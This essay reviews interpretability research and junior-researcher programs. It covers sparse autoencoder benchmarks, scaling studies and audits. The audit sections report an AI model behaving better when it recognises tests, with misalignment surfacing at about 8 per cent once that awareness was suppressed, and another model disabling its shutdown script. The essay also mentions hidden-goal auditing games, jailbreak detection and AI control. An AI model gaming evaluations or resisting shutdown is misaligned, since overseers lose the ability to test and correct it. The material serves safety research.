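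Nanda's 50 participants produced 30 papers, usually working in pairs. Those papers could have as many as 60 junior first authors between them, but some people wrote several and others may have written none, so 30 out of 50 is not a success rate. Conferences accepted 15 of the 30 papers but did not necessarily reject the rest, since Nanda notes that many of the papers were too recent to have finished peer review. He also says that almost everyone in his recent cohorts has published at least one conference paper as joint first author.

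That would be an exceptional record for people with so little experience, but Nanda had already watched them do research. Only about a quarter of the people who start his online phase reach the research phase, and a much smaller fraction of applicants do. Some of the others publish too. In one cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten people who hadn't got past the online phase write papers from their two-week projects. So people can succeed without a place in Berkeley, though they do seem to need his help.

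### Projects that never became papers

Calculating a failure rate requires a list of every project at its start, and neither MATS nor Nanda appears to publish one. The closest figures cover all of MATS's subjects, not just interpretability. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 50 of the 63 participants in the winter 2023–24 program applied for the extension and 36 got in. Three quarters of those 36 released something, which is about 27 people, or 43 per cent of the original cohort. The true share is probably higher, since some of the 27 participants who didn't do the extension may also have published, but nobody tracked them.

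Many of the missing papers may have been unfinished rather than wrong. Almost everyone who continued into the extension said that after ten weeks they were only starting to build momentum and were far from having publishable results, and none of them dropped out. When MATS asked whether their output had met their goals, only 16 people answered, and they divided evenly between below, at and above expectations. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors had been more optimistic during the main program, when they thought 77 per cent of the people they assessed could achieve a top conference paper. That was a judgement of ability, and MATS later counted peer-reviewed papers of any kind for only about 15 to 21 people in the extension.

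Published papers also vary widely in how often they are cited. For its summer 2024 cohort of about 90 people, MATS lists, among others, five interpretability papers with 0, 7, 8, 14 and 48 citations. The most cited of these describes a better way to train sparse autoencoders. The uncited paper, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and their co-author Jason Gross, may be the most rigorous of the five. It revises earlier explanations of how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra, including one from a 2023 paper that Nanda co-wrote. The researchers turned their explanation into a mathematical proof that guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee. Citation counts are therefore a poor way to find sound results.

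One famous paper can be enough to show that a junior researcher with good supervision can make a real contribution, but famous papers don't help estimate the average junior researcher's contribution. Suppose two programs each produce five excellent papers, one with 50 participants and the other with 500. Anyone who saw only the papers would think the programs were equally good, although the smaller one produced ten times as many per participant.

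### What the same people would have done otherwise

To work out how much a program added, even from a complete list of its projects, one has to subtract what the participants would have produced elsewhere and what their mentors would have done with the time. If a program produced five excellent papers and three would have appeared anyway, it added two, less whatever the mentors gave up. Strong applicants are the most likely to write good papers, but also the most likely to have written them elsewhere, so the more selective a program is, the more its results overstate its effect.

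Nanda points out that people he supervised at MATS published the first paper on transcoders nine months before Anthropic's well-known papers on them, which is impressive for a small team. If Anthropic would have developed transcoders on the same schedule anyway, the MATS paper gave the field the method roughly nine months sooner. The gain was larger if Anthropic built on the MATS paper.

According to Nanda, the median participant in his online phase rates it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. But people find it hard to judge the value of something they didn't do, and they may rate the phase generously because Nanda is still deciding whether to take them on.

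Nanda's selection process could supply better evidence. In each cohort, some people narrowly get into the research phase and others narrowly miss it, and the two groups should be similar in ability. Comparing their publications two years later would give a fair estimate of what the extra twelve weeks with a mentor added. The comparison would need several cohorts, since only about eight people advance each time, and nobody seems to have published one.

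## Do findings on small models carry over to frontier systems and to safety?

Nearly all the models that junior researchers studied in the papers above are much smaller than the ones companies deploy. A result about a small model can reduce AI risk only if it also holds in larger models and somebody can use it to prevent harm. The method also has to work better than simpler ones to be worth using. Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders work on a larger model when it used them to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but simpler methods have outperformed them in most comparisons since then.

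### The same mechanism in larger models

In 2023, most circuit analysis of language models concerned models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter model. They studied how it outputs the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it works out which answer is right.

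Smaller models in the same family can't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while Chinchilla managed 68 per cent. A student who could afford only the smaller version would not have had this behaviour to study. The team suspected that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, so a small model that had seen more of them might learn the skill.

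They began with a shortcut that needs no patching. Apart from one scaling factor, a model's final logits are the sum of what every attention head and every block of neurons contributes, so a single run gives each component's direct effect on the answer. If *c* is a component's contribution to the logit for a letter, its net effect is

c(right letter) − ¼ [c(A) + c(B) + c(C) + c(D)]

Suppose the correct answer is A, and a head adds 2.0 to the logit for A and 0.4 to the logit for each of the other three letters. The average increase is 0.8, so the head's net effect is 2.0 minus 0.8, or 1.2. A head that raised all four letters equally would score zero, because it wouldn't help the model choose between them. Over 128 questions, 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. Patching those 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

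The methods therefore worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation was less successful. Some of the 45 components were heads that attended to the right letter and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues thought these heads found the letter partly by its position in the list. This explained the heads' behaviour fairly well when the answers had the usual labels, but only partially when the team replaced A to D with random letters. The team also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched individually.

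The Chinchilla work had no small-model version of the same circuit to compare with. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three mechanisms across six open models. The first handles the sentences about Mary and John. The second, induction, continues repeated sequences, so if B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. The third recalls facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh switched off attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80 per cent of the model's performance.

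| Model | Mary and John | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In Pythia every head computes its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5 several heads share them (grouped-query attention). Venkatesh concludes that this difference matters more than size. Most frontier models share keys and values in a similar way, so they may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

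The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the largest Qwen model, 28 heads share four sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts seven heads at once. The preprint's text and table also give different counts of the heads the smallest Qwen model needs for facts, so that entry has two numbers. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Removing it may damage the model's handling of any sentence, and Venkatesh's control can't rule that out because it removes a random head from a middle layer. The two families also differ in their training data. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without shared keys and values, could isolate the cause.

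The results do show that studying only the smallest model in a family can mislead. Both Qwen2.5-0.5B and the next size up prefer the right name in the Mary and John task, but the most important head is in the last layer of the smaller model and the first layer of the larger one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines which parts of a claim about circuits should generalise across models, and finds that training milestones are highly correlated, with some differences in timing. Findings about when a mechanism forms may therefore transfer better than findings about where it is located.

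Evidence from the laboratories' newest systems is scarcer because outsiders can't examine their internals. Venkatesh cites a 2025 finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that supports the usual view: circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate. None of the three mechanisms in the table has much to do with safety, and Venkatesh leaves open whether the same pattern would hold for deception.

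### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Several teams compared sparse autoencoders with methods that need less compute in 2025, mostly using Gemma 2 and Google's released autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on two tasks for each of 500 concepts: detection, which means recognising passages that contain the concept, and steering, which means making the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests.

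One of their baselines, difference in means, takes a few lines of code. From 144 labelled examples per concept, it computes a direction in the model's activations **x**:

**w** = (mean of **x** with the concept) − (mean of **x** without it)

The dot product **x** · **w** measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of **w** to the activations steers the model towards that concept. Another baseline for steering is to write a prompt that asks for the concept.

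The researchers scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

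| Method | Detection (average) | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter (LoRA) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled data | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – | – |

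The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so the autoencoder's average means that at least five in six of its steered answers got a zero on at least one criterion. Part of the problem was the features' descriptions, which a language model had written and which Wu and colleagues thought often missed abstract concepts. When they used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection improved greatly, but only to about the level of a classifier that counts words without looking inside the model, and steering didn't improve. Prompting gained far more from the larger model than autoencoders did. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if this pattern continued, autoencoders would be even less competitive for steering frontier models.

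Prompting has an unfair advantage in steering because developers train chat models to follow prompts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on probing, which they expected to suit autoencoders better. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, on 113 datasets. One task was to recognise which newspaper headlines had run on the front page. For each dataset, they selected the probe that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples, first choosing only among standard probes and then adding autoencoder probes to the options. With plenty of clean data, adding them led to an autoencoder probe being selected for 14 of the 113 datasets and to slightly worse results overall. Autoencoders also brought no average gain when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did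 worse than logistic regression when the new examples differed from the training data.

The two lead authors did this work in Nanda's MATS group, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They write there that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline. A junior researcher who stopped at the first comparison could easily have published the opposite conclusion.

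In a test closer to safety, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect when a user was asking for something harmful. They tested the probes on requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, scored an AUROC of 0.999 even on these unfamiliar examples.

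A probe built from a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe built from about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team had expected a probe with so few features to generalise better, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to discard useful information. When a linear probe read Google's autoencoder reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

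Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts was one that responded to question marks. Fixing this flaw probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was a little unfair to autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods.

Only the steering result supports methods that ignore a model's internals. In all three studies, the best detection method used the model's activations, as an autoencoder does, but took far fewer resources to build. Smith and colleagues expected that companies could already use linear probes to monitor frontier models with few resources.

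### How researchers defended autoencoders in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They relabelled features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On some of the sites they tried, steering then came close to the score that *AxBench* reported for LoRA, though it still trailed prompting. Because their procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, it shows that some features steer well but doesn't establish that a researcher can find one for any concept she needs. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

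Peng, Movva and colleagues accept in *Position* that autoencoders may be a poor choice when researchers already know which concept they want. They think autoencoders are much better for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This would explain why the benchmark results are so bad, since a benchmark has to name its concepts in advance.

Experiments on synthetic data whose true features the researchers knew give less reason for optimism. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, three of four leading autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An autoencoder with a good reconstruction score can therefore miss most of the true features. The task may be easier on real activations, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

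### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

If autoencoders are best for discovery, they should do well in audits, where the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and an autoencoder helped the auditors extract it. But the auditors also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to implant the goal, so some of the successful approaches amounted to a clever search for suspicious text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team admires the work but doubts that such a search would succeed on a real hidden goal.

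*AuditBench* (2026) gives an AI agent various tools and measures how often it identifies a model's hidden behaviour. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models, but made almost no difference on another. The most successful tools overall used only the model's inputs and outputs. These averages fit well with Segerie's objection that other methods can do interpretability's job, though the gain on the first group would still be useful if the activation tools caught behaviours that the other tools missed.

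It is also unclear how closely these games resemble the real problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. Results can vary greatly with the details of this fine-tuning, and a tool that finds an implanted behaviour may not find one that arose naturally.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence, because it concerned a commercial model that the company was about to release. Google DeepMind's team tells the story in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations:

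**x** → **x** − α **v**

Here **v** is the direction and α sets how much of it to remove. The misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. Intervening on the model's internals revealed misaligned behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. A more realistic test might also have revealed it, but the model could apparently recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to write such a test.

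If **v** also contained something related to misbehaviour, removing it could have caused some of the 8 per cent instead of exposing it. Google DeepMind's team doubts this happened, but lists it as something researchers must check. They also consider current alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use. They do not report that Anthropic changed its release plans because of the finding. Of these cases, this is still the closest to the kind of audit Olah hoped for in 2019, and it required neither a circuit nor a full account of the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

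Google DeepMind's own investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much researchers can learn without examining the model's internals. In a simulated computer environment, Gemini sometimes disabled the script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. But its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

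### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its approach

According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda, who leads the team, hoped to pick up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and fill the gaps with other safety methods, rather than fully reverse engineer the model as he had once hoped. The team explained the change publicly at the start of December, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a leading example.

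The team had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders, judging progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of features. They later realised that, although an error of zero would have been wonderful, nobody could say how useful it was to reduce a large error slightly. They learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a method could plainly fail. They also came to think that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability had made little progress on the heuristics. Greenblatt had reached a similar view years earlier from his work on "is" and "was".

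AI models had changed too. Models that recognise when they are being tested were mostly a theoretical worry before 2025, but researchers could now study one directly. The team therefore recommends starting from a real safety problem and choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model whose results indicate progress on it. They then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes, and develop more complex ones only when those fail. They aim to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

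The team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of settings likely to be useful, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that great projects on such models are possible, but wants a convincing reason for each one. A starter project that traces another circuit in GPT-2 small would probably not qualify unless it tested a method usable elsewhere.

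The change doesn't make the field much harder to enter. At two bytes per weight, Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 gigabytes, which just fits on a good consumer graphics card. Smith and colleagues used about 8,900 prompts. If these average 200 tokens, running them through the model takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or just under an hour on an ordinary GPU, and training a linear probe on the results adds very little. The team also expects its approach to suit people outside the large laboratories, since simple methods tend to need less compute. Choosing the question becomes harder, though. Unlike someone who reproduces a published circuit, a student who designs a proxy task has to judge which problems matter for safety and whether success on the task would be evidence of progress. Mentors, who are already scarce, supply much of that judgement.

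Critics questioned whether this was the right lesson. One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the benefits of the most important scientific discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to justify theirs in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that working with model internals takes extra effort, yet interpretability researchers have to compete with methods that don't require it. It argues that, in time, only work that outperforms those methods will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The Google DeepMind team partly anticipated this objection, noting that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden goal or predict the effect of an intervention. They also want some of the field to continue with open-ended science, but disagree among themselves about how much.

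### What small models have contributed

Defenders of small-model work can argue that small models supply methods and concepts, and that they allow controlled tests that large models don't. They can make this argument without claiming that a circuit in GPT-2 small explains how a frontier model works.

Methods developed on small models have a good record of working on larger ones. Activation patching worked on Chinchilla after researchers had practised it on GPT-2 small, and laboratories applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models after researchers had used them on Pythia-70M. Methods seem to carry over better than explanations do. The Google DeepMind team agrees. It values its work on how models represent whether they know about a person or thing more as evidence about autoencoders than for what it revealed about false answers. But a method that carries over isn't necessarily worth using.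 Google spent heavily on Gemma Scope before anyone had shown that its autoencoders could outperform a linear probe.

Researchers also used small models to discover that sparse autoencoders didn't beat simpler methods, and junior researchers led one of the three main comparisons. The results influenced safety research by helping to persuade a frontier laboratory's team to move most of its effort away from autoencoders, though they didn't directly prevent any harm. The finding also seems to hold in a much larger model, Sonnet 4.5, where autoencoders didn't beat a simple direction either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes an even stronger case for small-scale work, because its synthetic data allowed a test that is impossible on any real language model.

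Controlled tests have mostly been good at exposing weak methods. They are less informative about dangerous behaviour, because small models often lack it. Smaller models in the Chinchilla family couldn't answer multiple-choice questions by letter, and before 2025 researchers saw little sign that models could recognise when they were being tested. Fine-tuning can produce some of the missing behaviours, as it did with emergent misalignment, but Turner and colleagues knew what to look for because an earlier team had found the effect in a larger model.

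## When does easy entry justify funding an agenda over its alternatives?

A funder who wants to reduce the risk from AI has good reason to ask how easy an agenda is to enter. If one kind of research costs half as much per person as another, the same budget pays for twice as many people, and their combined work may be worth more even if each project is worth less. Ease of entry is therefore part of an agenda's expected safety value, but it is a mistake to treat the number of people who enter as the benefit itself.

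### A model with two limits

A shorter version of the earlier intake formula keeps only money and mentor time, the two limits that mattered most at MATS. If each person costs *c* and needs *h* mentor hours a week, and the program has *H* mentor hours a week in total, the number of people it can take is

n = min(budget / c, H / h)

Let *v* be the direct safety value of one person's project, and *t* the value that training adds through what the person does afterwards. The program is then worth

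n × (v + t)

This example compares two hypothetical agendas under a budget of $600,000. Agenda A requires $60,000 and 2 mentor hours per week for each person, close to what a MATS place required in the winter of 2023–24, and each project has a direct value of 1. Agenda B requires $100,000 and 4 mentor hours per week for each person, and each project has a direct value of 2. In both agendas, training adds a value of 0.5 per person.

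| Mentor time | People in A | Value of A | People in B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 10 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| 12 hours | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 12 hours, and A also needs 4 per person | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

With 40 mentor hours, money runs out before mentor time in both agendas, and the agendas have equal total value. A funder who judged by intake would still strongly prefer A, even though B's projects have more direct value in total (12 against 10). With 12 hours, mentor time runs out first, and A comes out ahead because it needs half as much supervision. Both agendas then have a direct value of 6, so A's lead comes entirely from training three more people.

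If A also turns out to need 4 hours per person, its lower price no longer provides any extra places, but it leaves $420,000 unspent, compared with $300,000. At the rate in the table's first row, the extra $120,000 would buy exactly the 3 units of value by which A falls short, but only somewhere with spare mentors.

The general rule is to compare (v + t) / c when money is short and (v + t) / h when mentor time is short. Mentor time now seems scarcer than money, so the case for interpretability depends less on cheap experiments than on whether its junior researchers need less supervision than those in other areas. Nobody seems to have published mentor hours by research area. A comment under *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, which expected in April 2024 that a shortage of managers would limit its growth. This is only one team's view, but it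 gives no reason to think interpretability needs unusually little supervision.

Estimating *v* and *t* is much harder than estimating *c* and *h*. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to estimate the benefits of programs such as an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends. It measures these benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", so a funder can compare very different programs, but someone still has to judge how much a year of research on each subject reduces the risk from AI.

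### When similar projects add less

The model so far assumes that the tenth project in an agenda is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that each additional project is worth 90 per cent as much as the one before it. The direct value of *n* projects is then

v × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

Ten projects in A now have a direct value of 6.5 instead of 10, and six in B have 9.4 instead of 12. With training included and plenty of mentor time, A is worth 11.5 and B 12.4. A funder can do better by splitting the $600,000 evenly between them. Five people in A and three in B are together worth 13.5.

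Rocket and colleagues write that when MATS chooses mentors, the value of adding one depends on which others it has already chosen, and that MATS wants a varied set of research agendas in case some fail. They also point out that agendas can complement each other, so a new project might be worth more because of the existing ones.

Projects that other funders support count too. If ten similar projects in A already exist elsewhere, the next ten have a direct value of only 2.3. Nobody has measured the real rate of decline for interpretability, and 90 per cent is only an illustration. Shlegeris guessed in 2022 that the benefits of explaining one more easy behaviour might tail off after about ten projects.

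### What it costs to start on something else

Advocates of other agendas also say that theirs is easy to enter. Evaluations, or evals, measure what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually from its behaviour alone. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) says the field requires less background knowledge than many others, which makes it much easier to start in. It also says beginners can attempt many simple questions with little or no supervision, though a project is more likely to succeed with some mentorship. Apollo runs evaluations itself and has an interest in attracting people to the field, as Olah and Amodei did with interpretability.

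Compute is no obstacle to a simple evaluation. Suppose a student asks a model 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each and gets 200-token answers. At the prices *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives for two older models, this would cost $22.50 on Claude Opus 4.1 ($15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens) and 13 cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash ($0.10 and $0.40). The student needs no graphics card, and can study a much more capable model than anyone can do interpretability research on at home.

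Evaluating agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can cost far more. According to the same article, one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, costs between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500. Testing nine models once each on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, and eight repetitions would have cost about $320,000.

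Repetition matters because single runs can mislead. On one benchmark of customer service tasks, performance can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had the same 60 per cent chance on every task, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or under 2 per cent, so it must be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. A student who can afford only one run can't tell which tasks the agent does reliably. A beginner could also mistake a flaw in the test for the model's ability, since an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in the benchmark's original version.

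Researchers have found ways to shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks. One method cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full result to within about 2 per cent. For agent benchmarks, the best comparable reduction is by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Paid access has made simple evaluations about as easy to start on as patching GPT-2 small, but the most realistic tests of frontier agents remain too expensive for many outside groups. Interpretability is similarly divided between accessible patching experiments and expensive full sets of sparse autoencoders.

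Research on fixing known failures is also inexpensive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) trained open models with 2 to 7 billion weights to be less deceptive, harder to jailbreak or less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). Each training run took about half an hour on an H200, or about $1.50 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Demonstrations, in which researchers deliberately produce a dangerous trait to study it, can cost as little. For example, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with half a billion weights.

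Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily judge. A student can run small experiments, such as training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Chen and colleagues count scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike failures that public benchmarks already measure. A junior researcher in this area probably needs more help to tell whether an experiment has worked.

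Theory needs no compute, but it often requires a lot of mathematics. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, Nanda asked applicants to spend ten hours on a small interpretability problem, while David Dalrymple, who works on provable safety, asked his applicants to name their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and explain why. A capable programmer could learn enough in a few weeks to attempt Nanda's task, but few could prepare for Dalrymple's question that quickly. Most governance research also needs no compute. MATS had concentrated on technical research until then, but Rocket and colleagues thought governance would benefit from more mentorship programs and planned to add mentors.

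| Agenda | Compute for a first project | Access to models | Where a beginner most needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | almost none on GPT-2 small | downloadable weights | checking that an explanation is right |
| Simple evaluations | cents to tens of dollars | paid access or open models | choosing a sound measure |
| Evaluations of frontier agents | up to thousands of dollars a run | paid access | software, and money for repeated runs |
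| Fixes and demonstrations | a few dollars per training run | weights, or paid fine-tuning | finding side effects |
| Scalable oversight | several training runs on small models | weights, or paid fine-tuning | deciding what counts as success |
| Theory | none | none | mathematics and choice of problem |
| Governance | usually none | usually none | knowledge of institutions |

The last column is an informed guess, because the published figures cover money and hardware far better than supervision. Interpretability has no clear compute advantage over simple evaluations, demonstrations or fixes for measured failures, and theory and governance need even less compute. Interpretability may still have better teaching materials, as the Mary and John exercise suggests.

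These agendas also differ in how useful a good result is. Apollo argues that evaluations already influence decisions about releasing models, but that they don't make a model safer by themselves and can test only a small fraction of the inputs it might receive. It expects good interpretability tools to give more precise information. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that full explanations of a model's mechanisms are still far from providing that information, although simple methods that read activations have been useful.

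### Whether the skills transfer

Segerie wanted interpretability to attract technical people, most of whom would then move to other work. Whether this is a good plan depends on how much of what they learn is useful elsewhere.

The best evidence would be a study that counted the people who changed topic and compared their later work with that of people who started in the new field. No such study seems to exist. *Where do MATS alumni go?* surveyed alumni, but it doesn't show whether someone who began with sparse autoencoders now works on evaluations.

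In MATS's winter survey, scholars rated themselves out of 10 at the start and end of the program. On average, their ratings rose by 1.53 points for technical skill in their own research direction, 1.93 for understanding of the field's major agendas, and 1.35 for research taste, which MATS defined as the ability to change direction without help. This suggests that a good part of what they thought they had gained would be useful in another subject. But these self-assessments cover every subject at MATS, so they don't show that interpretability teaches general skills better than, say, evaluations would.

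Employers' advice supports this. Apollo Research tells aspiring evaluators that their early research experience probably doesn't need to be closely related to evaluations, as long as it is broadly in machine learning. Apollo values experimental design, software engineering and looking for alternative explanations, all of which an interpretability project can teach. But it also wants people who can prompt and fine-tune models and build agents. A student who spends six months tracing circuits in GPT-2 small may never try any of these.

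Researchers can move from interpretability to other safety research. Within about a year of doubting Redwood's interpretability work, Shlegeris and Greenblatt had co-written a paper on AI control, which tests ways of monitoring AI systems against simulated misaligned ones. But they were already experienced, so their example is weak evidence about junior researchers.

In the example, a project in B has twice the direct value of one in A, so a person trained in A who keeps more than half of their effectiveness after moving to B will do more good there. But the same person could have trained in B from the start, without losing any skills in a move. Training people in A to work on B later makes sense only if B has no room for them yet, or if A can attract good people whom B never would. Recruitment is therefore a better argument for Segerie's plan than skill transfer alone.

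### What AI agents can do in a junior researcher's place

Much of a junior researcher's work is writing code, running experiments and trying variations, and AI agents have become good at this. Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached different conclusions about how much research these agents can do, though both used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in their main experiments.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, gave agents ten alignment failures to reduce. Five agents worked on each failure at once and could read each other's results. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model, receive a score and try again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

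(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 out of a maximum of 1 achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that improve performance on every benchmark. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The methods selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For jailbreaks, the agents' methods combined safety training with editing the refusal direction, the technique from the MATS paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, so this automated safety research used a junior team's interpretability finding.

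Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people on seven of the failures. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and were all too experienced to count as junior here. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model use, excluding GPUs and the initial literature review. Eight hours of one researcher's work cost $1,200 at the study's rate of pay.

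The people were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would still look about 5 points better than average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a cleaner test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

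Agents did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU credits to answer each. One question was about the structure of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

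They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses seemed reasonable to the authors. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

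Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They plan to test newer models, so the result may not hold for long.

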